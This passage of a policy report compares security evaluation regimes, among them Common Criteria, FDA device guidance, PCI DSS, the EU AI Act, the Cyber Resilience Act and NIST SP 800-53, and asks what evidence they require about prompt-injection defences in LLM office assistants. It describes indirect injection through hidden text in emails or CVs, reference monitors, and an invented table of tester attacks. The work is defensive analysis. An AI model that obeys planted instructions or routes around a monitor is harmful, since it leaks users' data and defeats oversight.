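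The strength of attack a product must resist and the evidence its developer must supply do not have to rise together. Under the Common Criteria, a product that moves from EAL6 to EAL7 faces attackers of the same strength but needs more formal evidence and fuller testing. For smart cards, by contrast, the Joint Interpretation Library expects at least EAL4 combined with the most demanding vulnerability analysis, which the Common Criteria otherwise requires only at EAL6 and EAL7. It does not require a semi-formal architecture description, on the grounds that the notation would not make the description more comprehensive.

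Critics have long complained that Common Criteria is slow and produces more paperwork than security. The text of the standard partly supports them. For the architecture description, the evaluator's only formal task is to confirm that "the information provided meets all requirements for content and presentation of evidence", so a well-written description of a mediocre product might pass. At EAL1, a successful evaluation shows only that the product works as its documentation states. The scheme also changes slowly. The 2022 edition was the first major revision since 2017, and evaluators may begin work with requirements written for the old edition until the end of 2027, according to atsec's summary of the transition rules, *CC:2022 & CEM:2022* (2023).

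There are good replies to the complaint about paperwork. The notes to the standard make the evaluator responsible for determining that the product really has the four properties, and the evaluator's own attacks do not depend on how well the supplier writes. One document can satisfy several requirements. The 2022 edition also incorporated evaluation methods for particular kinds of product, with more objective instructions for checking each security function.

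The complaint about cost is harder to settle, because the remarks in the table come from the scheme itself and include no figures for cost. They do suggest that a supplier pays much less if it designs for evaluation from the start than if it rebuilds a finished product. It is even harder to establish how much certification reduces successful attacks, because buyers who insist on certified products probably take other precautions too.

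### Medical devices in the United States

In December 2022, the US Congress added cybersecurity requirements for medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Under the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, a company that applies to sell such a device must submit a plan for finding and fixing flaws after the sale, and a list of all the device's software components. The company must also maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device is secure, and provide updates. It must fix critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible.

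These are mostly process rules. The statute does not mention architecture, although it allows the government to add requirements by regulation. The evidence about design comes from FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), in which the Food and Drug Administration, the agency that reviews the applications, recommends at least four "views" of the device's architecture. Each consists of diagrams with explanatory text:

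- The global system view shows the device and everything it connects to, such as hospital networks, cloud services and update servers.
- The multi-patient harm view explains how the system resists an attack that affects many devices at once. In the agency's example, all the bedside monitors on a network restart together, and the hospital does not have enough staff to watch every patient.
- The updateability and patchability view traces an update all the way to the device. If it crosses equipment that the manufacturer does not control, the design has to protect it there too.
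- The security use case views cover each function through which an attack could make the device unsafe or ineffective, in each state of the device, such as standby or delivering therapy.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers submit evidence that their protections work against the threats identified in the security architecture views, along with results from code analysis and tests with malformed input. A report on penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, should state the testers' expertise and independence, the scope, duration and methods of the test, and the findings. If an outside firm did the testing, the manufacturer should submit the firm's original report. The manufacturer should also explain why it left any finding unfixed.

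The guidance also explains why security faults need different treatment from other faults. A manufacturer may reasonably leave an ordinary fault unfixed if it is unlikely to occur, but may have to fix an unlikely security fault because an attacker can trigger it on purpose.

The FDA's guidance is not binding. A manufacturer can use other controls if it traces them to the risks they address, or omit an architecture view if it explains why the view does not fit. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* confirms that no specific technical measures are mandatory. In practice, the recommendations carry more weight than their non-binding status suggests. Blue Goat Cyber's *Missing security architecture views*, which paraphrases letters to applicants, reports that the FDA objects when a manufacturer submits a single block diagram as its whole architecture,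 or views without trust boundaries and data flows. Blue Goat Cyber is a consultancy that sells help with such applications, so it has a reason to stress how strict the reviewers are.

Delay is the main sanction. Blue Goat Cyber's *FDA Cybersecurity Guidance* explains that the FDA can put an application on hold if it lacks information the statute requires, while reviewers usually raise other gaps later. Manufacturers have also had to follow three final versions of the guidance since September 2023. The latest, from February 2026, mostly aligns the guidance with a new quality management regulation and, according to NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026), adds no new technical requirements.

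To show that their processes work, manufacturers should report the share of known flaws they have repaired, how long each repair took, and how long the repair took to reach devices in use. These figures could show whether manufacturers repair flaws faster than before, but not whether the architecture views prevented any flaws.

### Payment cards

The PCI Security Standards Council, which the card companies founded, publishes PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle card data. A company can have less of its network assessed if it divides the network, though the standard does not require it to.

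A shop might have ten payment terminals and 300 office computers on one network. Every office computer can communicate with the systems that hold card data, so the security assessment has to cover all of them. If the shop separates the two groups and filters the traffic between them, it can ask the assessor to leave the office computers out. The PCI Security Standards Council allows this only if an attacker who took over an excluded computer still could not affect the security of the card data. The council does not require the shop to show that its staff never open infected attachments.

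The shop then has to test the separation. Service providers must attack it at least every six months and after any change to it under requirement 11.4.6, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls*. *The Real Story Behind PCI Scope and Segmentation*, an article by the security firm GuidePoint Security, adds that the testers should check traffic in both directions and that the assessor uses their results to confirm the scope.

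Unusually, this arrangement rewards a company for a structure that limits what an attacker can reach. The company gets a smaller and presumably cheaper assessment, but loses that benefit if the structure fails the test. The reward also gives the company a reason to draw the boundary too tightly.

The known failures mostly concern the boundary between systems that are in scope and those that are excluded. Dark Reading's *Guidance Clarifies Scoping Principles Outlined in the PCI Data Security Standard* (2016), a reprint of a press release from the PCI Security Standards Council, refers to investigations that repeatedly found companies had not known that the breached systems held card data. Even a good filter at the boundary does not protect card data outside it. In the council's *Council CTO Discusses Scoping and Segmentation Guidance*, chief technology officer Troy Leach warns that attackers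 often start with excluded systems, because companies watch them less, and use them to try to reach the card data. GuidePoint Security writes that many penetration test reports omit the check of the separation, though it gives no figures and sells such tests itself.

Drawing the boundary has probably become harder. The PCI Security Standards Council first published guidance on the subject in 2016, and its *PCI DSS Scoping and Segmentation Guidance for Modern Network Architectures* (2024) describes how modern networks make it harder to determine the scope and keep the parts separate. None of these sources measures how many thefts of card data the rule has prevented.

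### What carries over to systems that contain a language model

An LLM has no specification to verify it against. At EAL4, a developer describes what the security functions do and how each module does it, then supplies the implementation. The evaluator checks each of these against the next. The supplier of an LLM could hand over the weights but has no design document explaining what each group of weights is for, so the evaluator would have nothing to compare them with.

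The software around the model can have a specification, but whether evaluating that software is enough depends on where the design places the model. Common Criteria includes in the security functions any component that they rely on or that could corrupt them. Even an arithmetic routine counts if it runs with full privileges, because an attacker who replaced it could take over the rest. By this test, a model that writes the monitor's rules or labels is part of the security functions, and nobody can complete the evaluation because the model has no specification. A model that only requests actions can stay outside the security functions if the system would enforce its rules even with an attacker in control of the model.

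For the office assistant, the supplier could adapt the existing requirements fairly directly. The entries in this table are invented.

| Requirement | What the supplier describes | How a tester attacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-protection | The assistant's credentials do not allow changes to the monitor or its policy | Use those credentials to try to edit the policy |
| Domain separation | Each employee's session has its own memory, and only the harness can write labels | Try to read another session's notes, and put a false label in an email |
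| Non-bypassability | The tools accept calls only from the monitor | Call each tool directly |
| Secure start-up | No tool works until the monitor has loaded all its rules | Send requests during a restart, with one file of rules missing |
| Harm to many users | A limit on outgoing messages applies to the whole company as well as to each employee | Plant one hostile file where every assistant will read it |
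| Updates | The monitor accepts only policies that the supplier has signed | Try to install an unsigned policy |

The rows on harm to many users and on updates come from the medical device views. The payment card rule adds a sensible requirement for new tests after any change to the separation. Some companies did not know where their card data was, and a supplier may similarly not know every route out of its assistant, so unknown routes are the first thing for an auditor to look for.

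The duty to repair flaws carries over only in part to LLM-based systems. When a tester finds a gap in the monitor's policy, the supplier can correct the rule and show that the gap is closed. If a hidden sentence makes the model falsify a summary, the supplier can train the model on that sentence but cannot show that a reworded version will fail. A deadline for removing every known weakness would therefore make sense for the monitor, but no supplier could meet it for the model.

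A Common Criteria evaluation covers one version of a product, so a slow evaluation would lag behind an assistant whose model changes several times a year. Because findings about the monitor usually still hold after the model changes, the supplier could have the monitor, the policy and the tools evaluated separately from the model. In the smart card industry, one company already has its chip evaluated, and others build on the result when they add their own software. Suppliers of assistants could likewise share an evaluated monitor, although each would still need to show that its own tools cannot bypass it.

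## What European Union law and standards require

Two European Union laws could require a supplier to produce evidence about the office assistant's design. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) regulates AI systems mainly according to their use, while the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers software and connected devices in general. Both require a written description of a product's architecture, but neither mentions prompt injection. In many cases, nobody outside the supplier has to read the description before the product goes on sale.

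### When the AI Act's cybersecurity duty applies

The AI Act's cybersecurity duty covers only high-risk systems, and an ordinary office assistant is not one of them. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) matched common kinds of agent with their legal duties. The AI Act mainly requires an assistant that handles mail and appointments to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system. An agent built the same way becomes high-risk if it screens job applications. If the supplier of the office assistant adds a feature that reads CVs and ranks the candidates, a hidden sentence that moves a CV up the ranking is an attack on a high-risk system.

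The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late, but the new dates do not depend on the standards.

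A system already on the market when the duties start to apply is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly, although a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. A recruitment assistant first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the cybersecurity duty until its supplier significantly redesigns it. Replacing an injection filter with a proper monitor might count as such a redesign, so suppliers have a small reason to put off the improvement.

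### What Article 15(5) covers

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The protective measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must address manipulated training data, manipulated pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

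Indirect injection fits the general duty well, since a stranger uses a weakness in the assistant to alter what it does. The Act does not settle whether the duty also covers direct injection by an employee. If an employee words a request so that the assistant gives her the salary file, the supplier could argue that she is not an unauthorised third party, because she is authorised to use the assistant. An assessor could reply that nobody authorised her to read that file.

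The article also does not define "resilient". It sets no maximum attack success rate and does not specify how many attempts or what level of attacker skill a system must withstand. A supplier could claim a tendency to resist attacks, a particular attack success rate, non-interference or containment, and would only have to argue that the choice suits the risks.

### The architecture description in Annex IV

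Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (the Act's term for the company that develops it or has it developed, and sells it under its own name) must compile the technical documentation listed in Annex IV. Several of the entries bear on injection:

- a description of the system's architecture, explaining how its software components build on or feed into each other
- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
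- the cybersecurity measures
- the test procedures, with logs and with reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- any later changes that the provider has planned in advance

An assessor can therefore already ask for architectural evidence about a high-risk system, but the Act sets few requirements for what that evidence must show. A diagram showing a monitor between the model and the tools might satisfy the first entry. Unlike the architecture description under Common Criteria, Annex IV does not require the provider to show that the model has no route around the monitor. The entry on assumptions may be more useful because it can give the assessor a specific statement to check, such as that only the monitor holds the password for the mail server.

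The Omnibus also simplifies documentation duties for small and mid-sized companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. A start-up that sells agents may therefore keep less detailed documentation than a large company with a similar product.

The same amending law shows that lawmakers can make architecture part of a legal test. It bans certain AI systems that can generate intimate images of people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban can apply even if the provider never intended such use, if the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or features make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards that reliably prevent them. An authority applying this test has to consider how the system works. Article 15(5) has no comparable wording about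 injected instructions.

### Who would examine an injection claim

A high-risk system has to pass a conformity assessment before it is sold. For many systems, the provider carries out the assessment alone, under a procedure called internal control. Others need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
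|---|---|
| Office assistant for mail and files | Nobody, under the AI Act |
| Assistant that ranks job applicants or judges creditworthiness | The provider |
| System that identifies people from their faces | The provider, if it has applied harmonised standards in full; otherwise a notified body |
| Assistant in a medical device that needs outside assessment | The notified body that assesses the device |
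| AI safety component in a machine | Whoever assesses the machine under machinery law |

The last row reflects another change in the Omnibus. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the Act's annex where the sector's own law governs, to avoid overlapping rules.

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested. Once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities treat its system as meeting the corresponding legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. As the table shows, such standards can also reduce outside scrutiny. The maker of a face-recognition system can do its own assessment with a full set of standards, but needs a notified body if no cybersecurity standard has been cited.

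A notified body can require more evidence or further tests if it finds the documentation unconvincing, and it must run tests itself if the provider's tests are inadequate. It can also get access to the trained model, but only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed. For an assistant in a medical device, it could ask the supplier to show that every tool call passes through the monitor.

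Nobody has these powers over the recruitment assistant before it goes on sale. The supplier's own staff check the documentation against the Act and the supplier signs a declaration of conformity, which makes this a first-party assessment however careful the staff are.

Nannini and colleagues point out that after the sale, a market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products) can request documentation and source code under Article 74. It can get the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and has exhausted checks based on testing, data and documentation or found them insufficient. Tests might be enough to check a claim about success rates, in which case the supplier could refuse to hand over the code. The authority has a good argument for access if the claim is that no CV can make the assistant send data outside the company, because no number of failed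 attacks can establish that claim.

Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that an Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026 introduces criminal penalties for failing to adopt required technical safeguards for high-risk systems. This gives a supplier a reason to keep evidence of its safeguards even if no authority has asked for it.

The customer receives less information than the authority. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the level of cybersecurity that the provider tested the system against and that the customer can expect. The instructions do not have to include the architecture description. An employer that buys the recruitment assistant may therefore learn its attack success rate but not whether it has a monitor.

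A bank is in a stronger position under a different law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to the EU's financial sector since January 2025. When a technology service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank, or someone it appoints, rights of access, inspection and audit. Preparing payments would probably qualify as such a function, although summarising newsletters hardly would. A bank that uses the office assistant for payments should therefore not have to bargain for access to the monitor's policy. However, DORA does not specify what the auditor should look for.

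For most assistants, the supplier would be the first to examine the claim that the system resists prompt injection, and a demanding customer might examine it next. A public authority would probably examine it only after a complaint or an incident.

### When a changed system needs a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

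Nannini and colleagues apply this definition to three ways in which an agent's behaviour can change. Choosing tools from a documented list or retrieving documents is not a modification if the provider tested and described that behaviour in advance. Further training on customers' data may be a modification. The hardest case is gradual drift, for example when an agent accumulates memories across sessions or combines its tools in unexpected ways. No single event marks the change, and the provider may not notice it.

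Suppose the recruitment assistant receives the calendar tool from the earlier example, which labelled some outside recipients as "inside" and so let a stranger's text cause a leak. If the provider had not planned for the tool, this fault would make the change a substantial modification because it affects cybersecurity. But the provider would learn of the fault only by checking the labels, so it has to examine the design to find out whether the law requires a new assessment.

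Changing the model invalidates the measured attack success rate, but the legal assessment may remain valid if the provider planned for the change and described how it would keep the system compliant. A valid declaration of conformity is therefore not evidence that anyone has tested the current model against prompt injection.

Nannini and colleagues recommend regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies, because without them a provider cannot distinguish drift from the ordinary randomness of a language model. They conclude that nobody can lawfully sell a high-risk agent whose drift is untraceable. They present this as current law, but after the Omnibus the duties it relies on do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

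### The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282

The draft standard prEN 18282, which defines direct and indirect prompt injection, should supply the technical detail for Article 15(5). CEN-CENELEC opened it for formal comment (the enquiry stage) on 7 May 2026 and listed 12 January 2027 as its publication date. Following the standard will create a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites the finished text.

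The Commission announced the first citation of a standard under the AI Act on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies the standard as EN 18286, on quality management, and explains that following it creates a presumption of conformity with Article 17 only. A provider's procedures can therefore be presumed to conform, but no comparable presumption exists for its system's resistance to attack.

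CEN-CENELEC acknowledges in the introduction to prEN 18282 that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the measures in the draft do not guarantee protection against every attack. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure if it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. A provider might argue that a planner like CaMeL's would block too much useful work and that a detector is enough, but it would have to put this argument in writing, where an assessor could challenge it.

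Two features of the scope and definitions may matter more than these principles. First, the draft covers only AI-specific cybersecurity and leaves conventional security to other standards. A reference monitor is ordinary software, so a supplier could argue that the standard does not cover it. That would be odd, because the monitor is the part of the system that best limits the effects of injection. However, the draft also covers the AI system's interaction with its operating environment, which supports including the monitor.

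Second, the draft's definition of data poisoning includes tampering with data that a system retrieves while running. A company file with hidden instructions could therefore count as both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. Which label applies could matter because the contents list gives data poisoning separate subclauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling attacks, while Clause 10.6, on generative AI including LLMs, has none. Clause 10.6 takes up less than a page in the German edition, according to the contents list published by DIN, the German standards institute.

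The full draft is on sale, but the free pages end partway through the definitions. The headings of the later clauses show their subjects but are not enough to answer the main questions about prompt injection.

| Clause | Subject | What the heading leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | Required outcomes | Whether a system must prevent particular actions or only reduce risk |
| 10.6 | Threats to generative AI, including LLMs | Whether limits must be enforced outside the model |
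| 11.5.4 | What testers assume the attacker knows | Whether the attacker knows the defence and can adapt to it |
| 11.8 | Combined tests and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers | Who the testers are, and how many attempts they make |
| 11.9 | Acceptance criteria | Whether there is a maximum success rate, or the provider sets its own |
| 12.6 | Documentation of measures and tests | Whether the provider must list every route out of the system |

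According to its scope, the standard provides "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure achieves its goal. If clause 11.9 lets the provider choose the figure, two suppliers could both claim conformity with very different success rates. If it sets one figure for all systems, that figure could be too strict for a system that sorts newsletters and too lax for one that makes payments.

The EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has also criticised how standards bodies work. In November 2026, she asked the Commission for more transparency in the development of AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

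### Does the draft require access control outside the model?

Nannini and colleagues argue that compliance for agents requires access control at a level the model cannot circumvent. In their example, an agent that summarises mail needs permission to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything, so its connection to the mail system should allow only reading, whatever instructions the prompt contains.

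This is their reading of the Act, not a quotation from the draft standard. When they wrote, most of the drafts were confidential. They explain that their statements about what the standards will require are inferences from the Act's requirements and not claims about the drafts' wording. (They also cite the cybersecurity duty as Article 15(4), although the draft standard refers to Article 15(5).)

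However, in a table of agent types, they attribute two points to the draft itself, the example of the mail agent that needs only read access and a warning about agents that can run any code. They worked from a version dated January 2026, four months before the enquiry, so the present draft may differ. Even if the example is still there, it is weaker than a requirement, and its weight would depend on whether it appears in the body of the standard or in an annex that is only informative.

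The legal inference is reasonable but not compelling. Article 15(5) calls for measures that suit the risks. A prompt or a detector alone seems unsuitable for an assistant that can send confidential files to strangers, because adaptive attackers have often defeated such defences. But a supplier could reasonably argue that a low attack success rate is enough for an assistant that can only misfile newsletters.

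Restricting access also solves only part of the problem, because the office assistant, unlike a summariser, needs permission to send mail. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey which found that current defences do not stop agents from doing harm through permissions they legitimately hold. A supplier could follow the read-only example wherever it applies and still have no rule about which data may go into a permitted email.

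An assessor working from the Act can ask to see the architecture and why it suits the risk. But no public part of the draft standard would let the assessor reject a system just because it lacks a monitor. Nannini and colleagues report that the think tank The Future Society expects the coming standards to address the risks from agents inadequately, and that recent catalogues of attacks on agents appeared too late for the January draft.

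### ETSI's baseline standard

ETSI, another European standards body, already has a finished standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223. It was adopted on 8 December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. The standard applies to AI systems whether or not they are high-risk, but following it is voluntary and does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

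The standard distinguishes between "shall", which marks a requirement, and "should", which marks a recommendation. Several of its requirements bear on injection:

- Developers and operators shall design systems to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs.
- They shall give the AI system only those permissions on other systems that its functions require, and assess the risks of those permissions.
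- Developers shall keep a clear audit trail of the system's design.
- Developers shall test every system as part of a security assessment before release.

An assessor checking conformity with EN 304 223 could therefore ask for the design records and the reasons for each permission. This would have caught one of the faults in the invented audit, the mail credential that also allowed deletion. But no provision requires every action to be checked, or requires controls that the model cannot alter. A supplier could give the assistant the permission it needs to send outside mail, document that decision, and let the model decide what to send.

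Some of the most useful provisions are only recommendations. Developers should share design documents with the companies that operate their systems, use independent security testers, and retest after a major update. A supplier's claim of conformity therefore does not entitle a bank that operates its system to see the design documents. The introduction mentions indirect prompt injection, but none of the provisions does. The closest one recommends checking that the model's outputs do not give operators or users unintended influence over the system. It does not mention outsiders, such as people who send emails that the system reads.

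A companion specification, TS 104 216, gives guidance that assessors can use to evaluate systems against these provisions. EN 304 223 lists it as an informative reference, so a supplier can conform to the standard without following it.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act can apply to an ordinary office assistant, since it covers software sold on its own as well as devices. It also covers the remote processing that a product needs to work, if the manufacturer is responsible for that processing. An assistant that runs purely as an online service, with no software for the customer to install, may fall outside the Act. The main requirements apply from December 2027.

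Based on a risk assessment, the manufacturer must design the product to protect against unauthorised access, limit its attack surface (the places where an attacker can reach it), and reduce the effect of incidents. Removing an unnecessary tool would limit the attack surface, and the monitor and the daily message limit would reduce the effect of an injection. The technical documentation must contain the risk assessment, test reports and an architecture description, and the requirement for the architecture description is worded almost the same as in Annex IV of the AI Act.

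A manufacturer may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and it is difficult to say how this requirement applies to LLMs, which are known to be capable of following injected instructions. It makes more sense to apply it only where an attacker could use that weakness to cause harm in the particular product. If the weakness counted by itself, no product with an LLM that reads outside text could comply. A supplier would then need evidence about the product's architecture to show that it complies, because a monitor that blocks the attacker's action is a better safeguard than a model that usually ignores the attacker.

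The manufacturer of an ordinary office assistant can probably assess its own product. Some more sensitive products, such as smart-home assistants and password managers, need an outside assessment unless the manufacturer follows suitable standards or a certification scheme. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) describes the standards ETSI has drafted for such products. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (2026) reports that several of them require modern encryption, secure default settings, a list of software components and a way to deliver updates. These measures are useful, but none would stop a hidden instruction in an email. Nannini and colleagues add that ETSI explicitly excluded browsers with AI agents from its browser standard.

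The first European standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act appeared on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities. According to Mondaq, they must give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. EchoLeak would probably not have triggered this duty, because nobody is known to have exploited it.

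Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act covers high-risk AI systems that are also products under that Act. Such a system is treated as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets those of the Cyber Resilience Act and its declaration of conformity shows that it reaches the required level of protection. The AI Act's assessment procedure normally applies, so the supplier of the recruitment assistant could still carry out its own assessment. For some more sensitive products, the stricter procedure of the Cyber Resilience Act applies to cybersecurity instead.

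Authorities have a clearer right to architectural evidence here than under Article 15(5) alone. On a reasoned request, they can obtain the internal documentation they need to assess how the manufacturer designed and developed the product. They could ask for a list of the assistant's tools and the rules of its monitor. The law does not require a monitor, so the manufacturer could defend another design that protects equally well.

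### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act sets separate duties for companies that develop general-purpose models, such as the model inside the office assistant. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act regards as posing systemic risk, must also carry out adversarial testing and ensure adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

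The AI Office can request documentation from a model's developer and conduct its own evaluations of the model. For models with systemic risk, the documentation must describe, where applicable, the system architecture and the measures for adversarial testing, so the office could request some architectural evidence. But this evidence concerns the model and any system the developer has built around it, and the developer may know nothing about a mail tool that another company later connects.

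The code leaves the choice of tests largely open. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports that the Commission has engaged Capgemini, Wavestone and the French testing laboratory LNE to develop methods and assess models on request. Their work covers what advanced models could do in cyberattacks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing programs to exploit them. A model could pass such an assessment and still be vulnerable to prompt injection, for example by following instructions in a stranger's email.

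Nannini and colleagues point out that the code applies to models and the harmonised standards to systems, and that neither can replace the other. The supplier of the office assistant can learn the model's known limits from the developer's documentation, but it cannot use the developer's compliance with the code as evidence that its own monitor works.

### German, French and Spanish guidance

In August 2025, the German and French cybersecurity agencies, BSI and ANSSI, published *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*. "Zero trust" means that no user or component is trusted automatically, even inside the company's network. The principles include strict authorisation, restrictions on inputs and outputs, isolation of components and continuous monitoring. These principles are closer to the design of the office assistant's monitor than anything in Article 15(5) is.

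The principles are guidance, so an assessor cannot reject a product just because it departs from them. But where a law or standard requires measures that suit the risk or reflect the state of the art, an assessor can cite the principles and ask the supplier why it chose something weaker. A bank can also make the principles a condition of its contract.

Data protection law offers another way to obtain evidence, and it already applies. The office assistant reads personal data in the mailbox, so the company using it must secure that data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In February 2026, the Spanish data protection authority published guidance on agents, which Nannini and colleagues describe as the first from an EU supervisory authority to focus on how agents are built as well as what they produce. The guidance confirms that a company remains responsible for how an agent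 handles personal data, however independently the agent acts.

Even though the assistant is not high-risk under the AI Act, a data protection authority can order companies to provide the information it needs for its work, which could include the assistant's permissions, data flows and access rules. The authority's power is limited to protecting personal data, so it could investigate an injection that leaks the salary file, but not one that leaks a printer design containing no personal data.

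## What American, British and international frameworks and industry certificates require

Both European laws require a description of a product's architecture, but neither requires a reference monitor. The US government's catalogue of security controls has an entry for one, but none of the catalogue's standard selections includes it. A federal agency can therefore use an office assistant without a monitor and still have every control in its selection. Most other frameworks outside the EU, and the certificates that suppliers show their customers, rely mainly on evidence about procedures.

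### How a US agency would assess the assistant

US federal agencies must choose the safeguards for their computer systems from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), which companies may also use. It is a catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the government. Each entry in the catalogue is called a control, such as a limit on failed logins.

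In a companion volume, SP 800-53B, NIST sorts the controls into three baselines, or starting selections. An agency that wanted to use the office assistant would go through these steps:

1. Officials rate the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. The highest of these ratings determines the baseline.
2. The agency adapts the baseline to the system. It has to record a reason for every control it drops, and it can add controls for threats the baseline does not cover.
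3. Assessors check the controls. In the moderate and high baselines, the assessors must be independent.
4. A senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

Assessors examine, interview and test. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, a set of notes on NIST's assessment guide, lists architectural designs among the documents to examine and includes the safeguards themselves among the things to assess. For the assistant's monitor, an assessor could read the rules and the code, ask the developers who can connect a new tool, and send the monitor a forbidden request. An American assessor can therefore collect architectural evidence if the agency's list of controls includes one about design.

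### Which American controls concern design

The table shows the controls in the catalogue that bear most directly on injection, and the baselines that include them.

| Control | What it would mean for the office assistant | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process isolation (SC-39) | Each running program has its own area of memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Least privilege (AC-6) | The assistant has only the permissions its work requires | No | Yes | Yes |
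| Information flow enforcement (AC-4) | Rules limit where data may go | No | Yes | Yes |
| Security function isolation (SC-3) | The monitor runs apart from the rest of the assistant | No | No | Yes |
| Developer architecture and design (SA-17) | The supplier hands over a design specification and a security architecture | No | No | Yes |
| Security and privacy attributes (AC-16) | Data carries labels, such as its origin | No | No | No |
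| Trusted path (SC-11) | The employee confirms an action through a channel that the model cannot imitate | No | No | No |
| Covert channel analysis (SC-31) | Somebody searches for side channels | No | No | No |
| Reference monitor (AC-25) | Every action passes a check that the model cannot alter | No | No | No |

An assistant that handles confidential files would probably be rated moderate or high, so the agency would start with least privilege and information flow enforcement. Both are useful, but an assistant could satisfy both and still forward a contract to a stranger.

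NIST's least-privilege control allows users, and programs acting for them, only the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". Because the assistant sometimes has to write to suppliers, a permanent credential for outside mail meets this requirement, even while the assistant is only summarising newsletters. NIST's catalogue includes an optional enhancement for changing permissions dynamically, but no baseline requires it. The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief lists a similar idea as an open research question. An agent would receive a permission for a single task and lose it immediately afterwards. The brief also notes a drawback, since much of an agent's value lies in recurring work such as updating a calendar every day from the inbox.

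Another optional addition to least privilege prevents chosen software from running with more privileges than its user has. No baseline includes it either. Specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute similarly advise that an agent should not open a record its user could not open.

Information flow enforcement depends on the policy the agency writes. A policy about network traffic, which a firewall can enforce, may not cover what the assistant puts into a permitted email. A system like FIDES, which compares labels on data before each action, would match an optional addition to this control called "object security and privacy attributes", but again no baseline includes this addition.

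The reference monitor control comes closest to the design this report has followed. An agency chooses which access policies the monitor enforces. The monitor must be tamperproof, always invoked and "small enough to be subject to analysis and testing", the three conditions Anderson set in 1972.

But an agency that added the control could still build a monitor that fails to stop prompt injection. NIST describes reference monitors as restricting access according to the identity of the user or program. The office assistant acts with the employee's identity whether the employee or a stranger's email prompted the action. A monitor that checks only identity would therefore let the assistant send any file the employee is allowed to send, even if the stranger's email prompted it. The monitor must also check where the request came from, so the agency would have to add the control on labels. The catalogue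 also allows decisions based on labels without regard to identity, but only in an optional addition to another control (AC-24) that no baseline includes.

SA-17, the control on developer architecture, is the nearest American equivalent to the architecture description in Common Criteria. Its opening words, reproduced in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 SA-17*, require the developer to produce a design specification and a security and privacy architecture. NIST's explanation of the control, as copied in *SA-17 Developer Security and Privacy Architecture and Design*, refers readers to Common Criteria for formal policy models and for designs that make testing easier. NIST adds that the control is especially important when an agency outsources development, as it does when it buys an assistant. At the moderate level, an agency would have to add this control itself or rely on the supplier's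 goodwill.

Testing has similar gaps. The moderate and high baselines require developers to test their systems, but no baseline includes penetration testing by the developer, threat modelling or attack surface reviews, which are all optional additions.

### What an agency can add

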